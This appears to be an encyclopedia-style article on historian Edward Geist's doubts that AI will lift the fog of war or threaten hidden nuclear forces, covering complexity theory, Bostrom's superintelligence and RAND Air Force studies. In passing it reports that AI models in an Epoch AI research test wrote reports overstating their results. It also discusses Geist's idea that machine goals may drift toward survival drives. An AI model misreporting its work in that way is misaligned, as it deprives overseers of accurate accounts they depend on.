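# Edward Geist's skepticism about transformative military AI

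## Who Edward Geist is and which claims he disputes

Edward Geist is an American historian and a senior policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the US government. He writes on nuclear strategy and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2015 he has argued that people who expect AI to transform war, whether they hope for it or dread it, overlook how hard some problems are for any computer, how bad wartime information usually is, and how much effort enemies put into deceiving whoever is watching. He makes this case at greatest length in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Oxford University Press, 2023).

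### From civil defense to computers

Geist studied Cold War history before he turned to AI. According to CISAC's *Edward Geist*, a profile from his time at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, he comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the US government built during the Second World War to enrich uranium. He earned a doctorate in history at the University of North Carolina in May 2013 and held nuclear security fellowships at RAND and then at Stanford. His dissertation compared how the Soviet Union and the United States prepared to protect civilians from nuclear attack. He published a book on the same subject, *Armageddon Insurance*, in 2019, according to the author note at the bookseller Kraina Książek. At Stanford he was also planning a simulation study of the different technical assumptions that the two superpowers used in their models of a nuclear exchange.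 That topic is close to his later question about AI, which is how far a commander can trust a computer's picture of a war.

Much of his work at RAND has been about Russia. RAND's *Edward Geist*, the institute's list of his publications, includes studies of Russian ground forces, the intervention in Syria, threats to the Baltic states and Russian planning for the opening phase of a war. His main writings on AI are these:

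- 2015: Geist, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*
- 2016: Geist, *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, in the same journal
- 2018: Geist and Lohn, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND paper
- 2021: *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND report in two volumes
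- 2023: *Deterrence under Uncertainty*
- 2024: *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND series
- 2025: *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* and *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, both from RAND
- 2026: Geist, Meyer and colleagues, *The Ecology of AI Risk*, in the journal *npj Complexity*
- 2026: Predd, Baker and colleagues, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper with Geist as a co-author (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual work)
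- 2026: *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, from RAND

Geist wrote the two *Bulletin* pieces and the 2023 book alone. He wrote much of the RAND work with co-authors, who share credit for its findings.

### Why nuclear deterrence depends on hiding

A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing potential attackers that it would retaliate with nuclear weapons. That threat must be credible even against a *disarming first strike*, an attack that destroys nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Nuclear powers therefore keep a *second-strike force*, made up of weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate.

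Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, explains in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that the United States and Russia keep land-based long-range missiles on such high alert that each side could launch them while the other's warheads were still arriving. The backup to those missiles is the second-strike force, which is meant to survive an attack and retaliate. The United States hides submarines in the deep ocean. Russia and China also have submarines but rely more on mobile missile launchers, in places like the Russian taiga. Britain and France keep their missiles at sea. A country with a secure second-strike force can manage with few weapons, and Britain and France sized theirs to get through Moscow's missile defenses rather than to match Russia's arsenal.

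*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Suppose one country learns to find nearly all of another's hidden launchers. In a crisis, its leaders have a reason to attack, since they might escape retaliation. The other side's leaders know this, so they have a reason to fire before they lose their weapons. The first country's leaders know that too, which makes waiting look even more dangerous, so the pressure to strike builds even if neither government wants a war.

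The damage can start without a war. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who studies technology and strategy, cites the 1980s as a warning. The United States was then combining more accurate missiles, multiple warheads per missile, plans for missile defense and better submarine hunting. In theory, this gave it a first-strike capability. Bracken (2020) writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that it led to paranoia and dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow.

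The attacker's task is hard, though. If an attacker destroys ninety-five of a hundred hidden missiles, the remaining five can still wreck several large cities. The attacker needs nearly complete knowledge of where everything is. In the 1990s some American officers began to predict that such knowledge would become possible.

### The promise of total sight

The *fog of war* is commanders' uncertainty about where forces are and what the enemy intends. The 1991 Gulf War persuaded many officers that sensors and computers could clear it. The American-led coalition reached a ceasefire within 100 hours of starting its ground operation and lost remarkably few people. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of technology and security, recounts this history in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), his review of Geist's book. He writes that many military decision-makers came away believing that a revolution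 in battlefield awareness was closer than ever.

In October 1996, General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, told a symposium that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes how the Air Force could already do some of this over Kosovo in 1999. Commanders redirected a U-2 spy plane to a new spot, analysts in California studied the pictures, and a command center in Italy passed target data to aircraft nearby, sometimes within 12 minutes. General John Jumper, the head of Air Combat Command, thought the rest was achievable, mainly through better links between sensors and faster processing of their data. One official at his command expected to reach Fogleman's goal around 2010. But to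 count the Serb vehicles that NATO had destroyed in the Kosovo campaign, experts had to visit the sites and tell real wrecks from decoys.

Fogleman's successor, General Michael Ryan, said in 2000 that the United States could point its whole surveillance apparatus at one area and find whatever mattered there. Finding "anything" in this sense means finding any chosen target. A disarming first strike requires finding *every* target at the same moment, across a continent or an ocean, so progress on the first task is only weak evidence about the second.

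Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the stronger kind of claim, at least for a limited area. In his 2001 book, *Lifting the Fog of War*, he predicted that American forces would come to "see everything of military significance in the combat zone." Geist, quoted by Lin, answers that lifting the fog of war is something computers "cannot be counted upon to do."

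### The same forecast applied to nuclear weapons

Gottemoeller's version is the most sweeping. Companies are putting networks of imaging satellites into low orbit that revisit the same place several times a day and can see through darkness and cloud. AI can quickly sort the many images and pick out changes, including in the position of a missile launcher. Gottemoeller grants that real-time tracking will not arrive at once, but the imaging and analytic tools already exist. She is more doubtful about submarines. For years she thought nobody would make the seas transparent, but quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to build more sensitive instruments, led her to wonder. She estimates that the second-strike forces of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France will become vulnerable at roughly the same time, 20 or 25 years after 2021. Hidden weapons would then be subject to the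 same use-or-lose pressure as missiles in silos. Even then, she does not treat disaster as certain, since equal vulnerability might be stabilizing and the nuclear powers could negotiate.

Bracken writes only about missiles on land, and his argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a "Super AI" or any single extraordinary sensor, such as a radar satellite that sees into tunnels. He starts from "touchpoints," a marketing term for any contact between a customer and a company, and treats the missile as the customer. Touchpoints include a satellite photograph, a spy's snapshot with map coordinates attached, and a covert app on a crew member's phone. The supply trucks and warhead teams that travel with the launcher can also give it away. Bracken counts twenty touchpoints, four of which existed in the Cold War, when even the aerial photographs of Cuba in 1962 were a day or two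 out of date. In such a system, AI directs all these collectors and merges what they gather into one picture, so an army that wants to evade it has to hide the trucks and phones as well as the missile.

Lin repeats Geist's summary of this argument, in which Bracken suggests that an age of "splendid situational awareness" has finally come. The phrase is Geist's, and it is stronger than what Bracken wrote. Bracken describes a contest in which hunters and hiders keep adapting to each other, and he expects governments to need many years to build organizations that can use so much data. Bracken's own version is therefore a better test of whether Geist is right.

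In the Modern War Institute's *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), James Johnson, a political scientist then at Dublin City University, argues that AI could make hunting submarines and mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before," partly through swarms of drones, and that an attacker might then destroy them without using nuclear weapons. Johnson concedes that the discussion is still largely theoretical. But he adds a point that computer science alone cannot answer: if a government merely believes that its weapons have become easy to find, deterrence already suffers, whether or not the belief is true or the other side means to attack.

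### A few terms from computer science

Geist draws much of his reply from the theory of computation. An *intractable problem* is one that a computer can solve in principle, but the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for this to be practical. In Lin's retelling, Geist's everyday example is a bureaucracy where an applicant needs a signature, but a clerk won't sign one form until the applicant produces another, which requires still more forms. Even though the clerks skip lunch and work overtime, the application may take centuries.

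Suppose, for example, that each form requires two more and that a clerk needs a minute for each. The tenth round brings about a thousand new forms, or a couple of days' work. The thirtieth brings about a billion, which would take about 2,000 years. A clerk who works twice as fast finishes only one more round in the same time, and a faster computer helps about as little with this kind of problem.

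That office is a *worst case*, the hardest instance of a problem of a given size. In a typical instance, most clerks might sign at once and the applicant would finish quickly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes this distinction about AI in general. Much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, while much of AI consists of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that solve in practice what nobody can solve efficiently in every case. The paper also argues that heuristics have limits that even a superhuman intelligence could not escape. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of machine intelligence beyond the human level, likewise applies the limits of practical computation to advanced AI. We can be fairly confident that such limits exist, but it is much less clear whether a hunt for missiles in a real war is closer to the worst case or the typical one.

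Three other terms come up in the dispute. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, which can make the model fail. For example, a program trained to spot launchers in summer photographs may miss them under snow. *Superintelligence* is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds humans in almost every field. Geist takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in order to attack the idea. *Fog-of-war machine* is Geist's own name for AI systems that one side uses to confuse and deceive the other.

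### What "hype" can mean

Geist is a skeptic of AI hype who thinks people exaggerate what the machines can do, how dangerous they are, and how much benefit they will bring. Fogleman and Owens welcomed the enormous capability they foresaw, while Gottemoeller and Johnson worry about much the same capability. Because these hopes and fears rest on similar forecasts of what sensors and computers will do, Geist's doubts about capability count against both.

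According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist argues that adversaries will continue to escape detection through ambiguity, mobility and complicated surroundings, however much sensors improve. He also observes in the book that military computers and networks have "time and again" disappointed people who expected them to change warfare. In a 2015 essay, reposted by TRANSCEND Media Service that August, he called the risks of self-improving machines "grossly exaggerated."

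He does worry about AI, however. In the 2015 essay, he also warned that the limited AI of the day could make nuclear dangers worse. His example was submarine-hunting drones from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which he thought might soon upend old strategic assumptions. That fear is close to the one he now disputes in Gottemoeller and Johnson. By 2023 his emphasis had shifted, and he argued in the book that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if second-strike forces stay safe. In a radio interview that December, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters*, he named military deception as the key development to worry about. He also said that machines' superior intelligence worried him less than the chance that they would bargain more ruthlessly than people do.

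## His case against all-powerful machine intelligence

Geist set out his general doubts about machine intelligence in an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published on July 30, 2015, eight years before his book on deterrence. The essay critiques Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a machine with roughly human abilities would probably learn to improve itself, and that it might then gain godlike power within "minutes, hours, or days." He argued that the machine would keep its original goals throughout, so people would have one chance to choose them well.

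Geist makes two claims against all-powerful machine intelligence, one stronger than the other. The milder claim is that technical hurdles will "likely forestall the sudden emergence" of an unstoppable superintelligence. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that the history of AI suggests superintelligence is "a practical impossibility." He grants that the same hurdles would not prevent human-level AI. If AI slowly advanced far beyond human ability, that would refute the stronger claim but not the milder one, which is only about sudden emergence.

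### Knowledge and the cost of using it

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create. He and Allen Newell, a RAND researcher, were building a program called the General Problem Solver. A user gave it a starting position, a goal and a set of rules, and the program looked for steps that shrank the distance between start and goal. It could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry. Simon and Newell also tried to make it improve itself. But it did badly on practical problems, and in 1976 Drew McDermott of Yale called it "a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles." Practical problems are usually hard because nobody has fully specified them.

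Geist takes his first premise from what researchers concluded next, that a program's power lies in its knowledge. For this reason, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford wrote in the 1970s that "almost any inference method will do." If so, a machine can't become superintelligent just by reasoning better. Geist thinks Bostrom confused reasoning with intelligence when he suggested that a superior mind might work out a good deal about the world from a few elementary facts.

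The second premise is that knowledge gets harder to use as it accumulates. By the end of the 1980s, mathematicians had shown that even very simple languages for storing knowledge in a computer were intractable, meaning that answering a simple query takes exponential time in the worst case. Suppose a program has to check whether a set of statements can all be true together, and can do no better than try every combination of true and false. Twenty statements give about a million combinations, and sixty give about a billion billion. Geist quotes Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research: "No amount of knowledge can solve an intractable problem in the worst case."

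Bostrom had conceded part of this, writing that a perfect reasoner, one that makes the best possible use of all its information, needs more computation than any physical computer could provide. *From AGI to ASI* describes a formal version called AIXI, an agent that is provably optimal across every environment a computer could in principle simulate. No real machine can run it exactly. Geist complains that Bostrom's superintelligences sit "uncomfortably close to this ideal," which is a fair criticism of some of Bostrom's scenarios. But there may be a lot of room between human ability and AIXI, and we can't infer from AIXI's impossibility how much of that room a machine could use.

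### EURISKO and the need for trial and error

Geist's third premise is that invention takes many failed attempts, however clever the inventor. His best evidence is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built to discover new concepts. Unlike the General Problem Solver, EURISKO could revise how it described a problem. It could add, change or delete both concepts and the rules it used to find new rules.

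Lenat entered EURISKO in a national wargame tournament in 1981. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of warships. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed in knowledge from the rulebook, and the program tested variations in simulated battles. Experienced players laughed at the fleet it produced, which then beat all of theirs by exploiting a combination of loopholes. The organizers changed the rules for 1982. EURISKO found a completely different strategy and won again.

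Most of EURISKO's ideas were stupid, though, and the program could identify the bad ones only by running battle after battle. Lenat had to weed out the hopeless lines of inquiry himself. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

The story supports Geist less firmly than he suggests. It shows that a self-modifying program of 1981 needed a human partner, but it also shows a program beating every expert in the room at a game its author didn't play, because it could lose thousands of simulated battles without harm. Trial and error can be much faster when a computer runs the trials than when each one is a real experiment.

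Protein folding is a harder test of Geist's argument. Bostrom had borrowed a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a machine works out how proteins fold, gets someone to mix proteins ordered by mail, and builds up from there to nanotechnology. Geist found this absurd, arguing that even smarter-than-human machines "could never escape the tedium" of research and development. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely achieved the first step, predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, which fits Geist's first premise well, but it could then predict a new protein's shape without a new experiment. His objection still applies better to the later steps of the scenario, where someone has to build things.

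### Goals that may not hold still

The fourth premise concerns machines that reorganize their own thinking. A stuck program can often make progress by describing its problem in higher-level concepts, which leave out most of the detail. Geist compared this to inventing a new language and translating the problem into it. Logic has no general method for checking that such a translation preserves meaning. So a machine that keeps inventing concepts may unintentionally change the meaning of its goals, "even in the course of ordinary reasoning." He expected "rapid goal mutation," probably toward some machine counterpart of the drives to survive and reproduce. His example is again EURISKO, whose changes to itself sometimes damaged its control structure. Lenat eventually had to restrict them.

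This argument has a gap, because the lack of a method that works for *every* translation doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular one. For instance, computer scientists have proved that certain compilers, which translate programs into machine code, preserve the meaning of what they translate. Whether anyone could do this for the goals of a large neural network is a much harder question.

The premise that a machine's goals can drift is also an odd one for a skeptic, because it is alarming. Geist used it against Bostrom's plan to give machines friendly values and rely on them to keep those values. He added that drift would also affect machines at or below human level, which he thought far more plausible than Bostrom's superintelligent ones. Yet he recommended spending the money for Bostrom's kind of safety research on existing dangers instead. If goals do drift in machines that people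 are likely to build, that seems more like a reason to study the drift.

### The limits bind people too

The main objection to Geist's essay is that complexity theory applies to human brains as much as to computers. An intractable problem is intractable for everyone, so intractability alone can't show that machines will fail to outdo people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem, as long as their rules of thumb were better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution.

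*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes every step of the skeptical argument, which fails if any step is wrong. Skeptics argue that most important tasks are intractable, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals can. They add that slightly larger solutions bring slightly larger rewards, which add up to little in the long run. But chess and Go are intractable in this sense, and machines beat the world's best players at both. Approximate answers are often good enough. Some obstacles can also be avoided. The US National Security Agency gets around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the mail or stealing keys instead of solving the hard mathematics.

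The technology writer Ramez Naam made a version of the skeptical argument that can be worked out in numbers. Suppose the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its ability, and a human team with an ability of 1 builds a machine with an ability of 2. That takes 2², or 4, units of work. If the machine works for as long as the team did, it does 8 units, which is enough to design a successor with an ability of √8, or about 2.8. The next machines reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4.

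So there is no runaway, and Geist's mild claim survives. His strong claim holds up less well, because the process ends with a machine four times as able as the team that started it. Naam's figure was more pessimistic, with the first machine designing a successor only 70 percent as able as itself. On these assumptions, that happens only if the machine gets a quarter of the working time its makers had. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also points out that the model holds resources fixed, while a capable machine might get more computers. Nobody knows whether the difficulty grows with the square of ability, faster, or more slowly.

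*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority in one or two areas may be enough for a decisive advantage, since human groups have repeatedly turned small leads in technology and planning into large ones. That is plausible when one side only has to beat a rival. Such superiority matters less for a disarming first strike, because a system much better than any human analyst may still fail to locate five missiles. The argument therefore weakens Geist's case against superintelligence more than his case about nuclear weapons.

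### From impossibility to particular limits

In his 2015 essay, Geist had called both the peril and the promise of AI greatly exaggerated. Two years later, *(Automated) planning for tomorrow* (Geist, 2017) made his view depend on observable progress in automated planning, the branch of AI that tries to write programs that can work out how to reach a goal. Theory had advanced a lot, he wrote, but practical performance had not kept up. Continued stagnation could hold back all of AI, while modest progress would bring modest economic and military uses. If planning took off as reinforcement learning had (a method in which programs learn from rewards), "the peril and promise of artificial intelligence might be fully realized."

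In 2025 RAND published *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a first attempt at a method for working out which limits no AGI could escape. It examines what would remain out of reach if superintelligence existed, whereas the 2015 essay addressed whether it could exist.

Chaos theory shows what such a limit can look like. Heninger and Johnson (2023) explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Halving the error in today's measurements then extends the useful forecast by one day, and making the measurements a thousand times better adds only ten. Extra intelligence can't recover information that nobody measured, and quantum physics rules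 out perfect measurement. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable too, though they say the science is unsettled. If they are right, even a superintelligence would have trouble manipulating people precisely over a long period.

This is a stronger kind of argument than the one from intractability because it limits what anyone can know and doesn't depend on worst cases, but it applies only to certain predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that a machine can far surpass humans without being omniscient, and that it would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly concludes that prediction has real limits but AI could still improve substantially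 on human intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* adds a physical limit, noting that building things takes time and energy however good the design is. Geist made a similar point about research and development in 2015.

The two co-authored papers of 2026 treat advanced AI as a serious policy problem. In one, Predd and colleagues, including Geist, argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security arrangement that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. They address the paper to people preparing for "transformative AI." In 2015 Geist called superintelligence "mostly a distraction" from the real challenges of AI. His co-authorship of this paper suggests that he now gives more weight to the possibility of large changes, though its views belong to all five authors.

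Geist and colleagues propose measuring AI risk with tools from ecology, and they derive three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. The proposal connects to Geist's 2015 essay, in which he expected machines' goals to drift toward something like survival and reproduction. He remarked there that ecological incentives might seem an obvious way to control such machines, although Bostrom had little faith in the idea. Because the goals programmers give each machine may not last, there is good reason to study how a population of machines behaves.

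Geist still believes that machine intelligence has firm limits, but he has softened the conclusion he drew from them in 2015, that the dangers of very capable machines hardly deserve attention.

### The premises against the record of 2026

Simon and Newell predicted in the 1950s that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Computers reached the chess milestone in the late 1990s but didn't produce important theorems in bulk until 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By djbinder's count, 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months, during a wave of AI results, more than between 1992 and 2025. djbinder also found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter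 of human results over the past decade.

Finding proofs is intractable in the worst case, so Geist's second premise might have led a reader in 2015 to expect much less. The premise is still true, but it was no guide to which problems machines would solve, because the problems mathematicians care about aren't the worst cases. Geist's 2015 statement that neural networks had yet to reason as EURISKO did is now clearly out of date. His third premise has held up better. Computers can check formal proofs, so a machine can try many mathematical ideas and easily discard the bad ones, much as EURISKO did with its simulated fleets.

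AI research is a better test of self-improvement, and the evidence there is mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46 percent of the October research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code that serves models to users. Geist wrote in 2017 that large effects would depend on a breakthrough, and part of that breakthrough seems to have happened, since tasks that take a person two to four hours require some planning.

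In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to invention. It asked models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. EURISKO had the same weakness in 1981. It produced plenty of ideas but was bad at judging them. Epoch's findings are compatible with OpenAI's, which cover tasks that somebody had already chosen, and both fit Geist's picture of machines that speed up research but still need people for some of the judgment. However, a success rate that doubled in seven months is weak evidence of a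 permanent limit.

Two AI results from late 2026 illustrate the difference between limits that someone has proved and limits that experts only believe in. On November 23, 2026, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many arithmetic operations certain calculations require, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both are sums over every way of picking one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the terms a minus sign. For a 20 by 20 grid, each sum has about 2.4 billion billion terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that calculates the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses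 only additions and multiplications, because the number of these operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. No future machine that calculates in this way can avoid the limit, although it might be able to approximate the permanent.

By contrast, a supposed limit on multiplication turned out to be wrong. Experts widely believed that multiplying two numbers of *n* digits takes at least on the order of *n* log *n* steps, as the mathematician David Harvey noted in October 2026. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, as Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. Many of the intractability results behind Geist's second premise rest on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check can't be solved quickly. Almost all experts believe it, and they have much better reasons than they had for the multiplication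 bound, but it remains unproved, unlike the limit on the permanent, which has now been proved.

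## Why more data and computing power may not lift the fog of war

Limits on computation matter to a general only if locating the enemy is one of the hard problems, and Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that it is. He also argues that much of what sensors and spies report in a war may be wrong, which would be a reason for doubt even if computers were infinitely fast. In a passage that Lin quotes, he calls the repeated disappointments of military computing "a straightforward implication of theoretical computer science" rather than a result of immature technology.

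### Reports that may be wrong

Geist gives examples of how information can be unreliable. Enemy agents may have planted the intelligence about troop movements, a faulty sensor may have distorted the data on a missile test, and the meteorologists "might be drunk or simply incompetent." A commander therefore has to decide which reports to ignore and how far to discount the rest. Lin explains that this requires a theory about the sources, which has to come from outside the reports because their reliability is in doubt. Collecting more data about the sources doesn't solve the problem, because those data may be wrong too.

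Suppose a missile launcher is hiding in one of 100 valleys. Every sensor detects it, but also gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the empty valleys. Five other valleys contain logging trucks that every sensor reports as launchers. The first sensor flags about eleven valleys: the right one, the five with trucks and about five empty ones. A second sensor, whose false alarms are in different empty valleys, cuts the list to about six. A hundredth sensor still leaves six, because every sensor reports the trucks as launchers. An analyst who knows about the trucks can look for something that sets them apart, but can't learn that they exist from the sensor reports.

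An attacker with weapons to spare could hit all six valleys. The opposite error, in which every sensor misses a launcher, is worse for a disarming first strike because the attacker won't know to target it.

Taken literally, though, Geist's argument would imply that nobody can learn which sources to trust. Intelligence agencies do learn this, by comparing old reports with what later turned out to be true, and weather forecasters do the same every day. This works when the truth comes out soon and often and the sources keep behaving as they did before. Neither condition holds for a disarming nuclear strike. Nobody has ever attempted one, and a source that was reliable for years in peacetime may fail as soon as war begins.

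Knowing where the weapons are would also remove only part of the uncertainty. In April 2025, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, distinguished predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are scarce. In its view, some uncertainty about what the enemy will do always remains, whatever software a commander uses.

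### Too many possible stories

The argument from computation starts with the difficulty of inferring the situation on the ground from reports, since many different situations could have produced the same ones. More reports rule out some of these situations, but the computer has to reconcile each new report with all the others, and in the worst case the work grows faster than anyone can add computers. Lin notes that the answer is also useful for a disarming strike only if it arrives before the launchers move.

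Suppose that a headquarters has 100 reports, each of which may be true or false, and wants to know which combinations make a consistent story. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

Now suppose that the reports fall into ten groups of ten, each about a different valley, and that nothing in one group bears on another. The computer can check each group separately. Each group has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so 10,240 checks are enough for all ten, and the computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. The headquarters has as many reports as before, but the problem is now easy because reports about different valleys don't depend on each other.

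So the volume of data is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. An extra report can even make it easier, because if the headquarters learns for certain that one of the 100 reports is true, the number of combinations halves. The work grows with the number of doubtful reports, so the two arguments, though logically independent, reinforce each other in practice.

### When easy cases and rough answers are enough

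Lin recommends the book to every strategic analyst, but he thinks computers may be better able to work out what is happening on a battlefield than the theory suggests. Intractability results concern the worst case, and a commander may meet only ordinary cases, like the reports that fall into groups. Engineers often rely on this. For example, programs that check chip designs solve logic puzzles with far more than 100 true-or-false variables, because real designs have a structure that lets the program skip nearly all the combinations. For Lin, the question is whether a designer can safely promise that the commander will never face a worst case. Detailed knowledge of the particular problem might justify that promise.

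The shortcut still works if there are a few connections between the groups. Suppose that all ten groups depend on some shared yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain informant is honest. The computer can repeat its 10,240 checks for every combination of answers. With 20 shared questions, this still takes far less than a second, but with 60 it takes more than three hours, and with 80 about 390 years. War tends to create such connections. Launchers drive from one region to another, one informant reports on several units, and the enemy has every reason to make the problem harder to divide. Nobody can work out from complexity theory alone how many connections a real hunt for launchers would involve, because that depends on the forces of a particular country. Geist's theoretical argument therefore leaves the outcome open.

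Lin also points out that an approximate answer may be good enough. For some problems, a fast method is guaranteed to find an answer within a fixed factor of the best one. If the factor is 2 and the shortest supply route is 100 kilometers long, the method will find a route of at most 200 kilometers. Approximate answers are often acceptable in conventional war, where a commander gains a great deal by finding half of the enemy's tanks, but not in a disarming nuclear strike, where missing a handful of launchers is too many. A computer can also judge 99 of 100 reports correctly and still place a launcher in the wrong valley because of the one it misjudged.

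The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the problem, and Lin warns that if those are wrong, the answer may be far from the best. Geist thinks this gives the enemy an opportunity, because programs that merge sensor data rely on shortcuts that it can learn to exploit.

### What RAND found on Air Force problems

Several RAND studies for the US Air Force examined how well AI handles practical military tasks. They predate the models of late 2026, so their performance results are outdated, but some of the obstacles they describe depend little on the quality of the model.

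Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, asked which AI systems suit which parts of planning and directing an air campaign. Geist co-wrote both volumes of the report. The Air Force needed help with this work. It plans its missions in a 72-hour cycle, but in the 1991 Gulf War 20 to 40 percent of flights changed between planning and execution. The team listed the features that make such planning problems hard and the capabilities that AI systems offer, and an online panel of experts rated how much each capability matters for each feature. The team then tried the method on three tasks: drawing up an air attack plan, managing sensors and recovering stranded personnel.

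The study's main finding was that the games in which AI had triumphed, such as chess, Go and StarCraft, are a poor guide to war. Game-playing programs exploit regularity, and in war, Walsh and colleagues write, "nature and the adversary intervene" to break it. Many military problems also lack large sets of labeled examples and fast, realistic simulators. EURISKO could fight and lose thousands of simulated battles in 1981 because the tournament's rulebook specified exactly how a battle worked, but no such rulebook exists for a real war. Walsh and colleagues still saw a role for AI. They recommended combining several methods, and they pointed to a planning program that had helped the United States move tanks and heavy artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks sooner than otherwise possible.

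The Air Force later asked RAND to consider what AI *cannot* do. RAND published its findings in the five volumes of *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024). Geist co-wrote the summary with Menthe, Zhang and colleagues (2024), and also co-wrote the volume on wargames. Other RAND researchers wrote the volumes on cybersecurity, spare parts and mission planning.

Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined AI systems that detect network intrusions and malware. Both tasks suffered from distribution shift. Data had to be recent to be useful, which limited the amount of training data and therefore how well the systems could perform. They proposed tests to estimate how quickly the data become outdated, and therefore how long a system can be used before it needs complete retraining.

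AI did better in a study of spare parts. Air Force units deploy with enough parts for 30 days, so someone has to predict which parts will fail. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) trained several models on historical data for the A-10C attack aircraft and compared them with the Air Force's own software. The AI model made better predictions and was much more cost-effective, although the existing method came close once the researchers updated it with data. They could not tell whether spares chosen from peacetime data would be adequate in a war. They concluded that AI "cannot alleviate the scarcity of wartime data," and it could not estimate truly rare failures, which may be more common in wartime.

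Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning to mission planning, using it to route aircraft through simulated enemy air defenses. The AI usually did worse than conventional optimization, but it could respond to a new threat in seconds instead of minutes. They suggested using it for an immediate rough plan while people worked out a better one. This illustrates Lin's point that approximate answers can be valuable in conventional war.

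Newer models remove some of these obstacles. Zhang and colleagues had to extract maintenance records from Air Force databases using scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean them. Scholl and colleagues found that mission planning needs software to connect a simulator with AI tools that are often written in a different programming language. Coding agents can now do much of this work and should make it easier to retrain a model whose data are out of date, but they can't supply records of a war that hasn't been fought.

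### Wargames without an answer key

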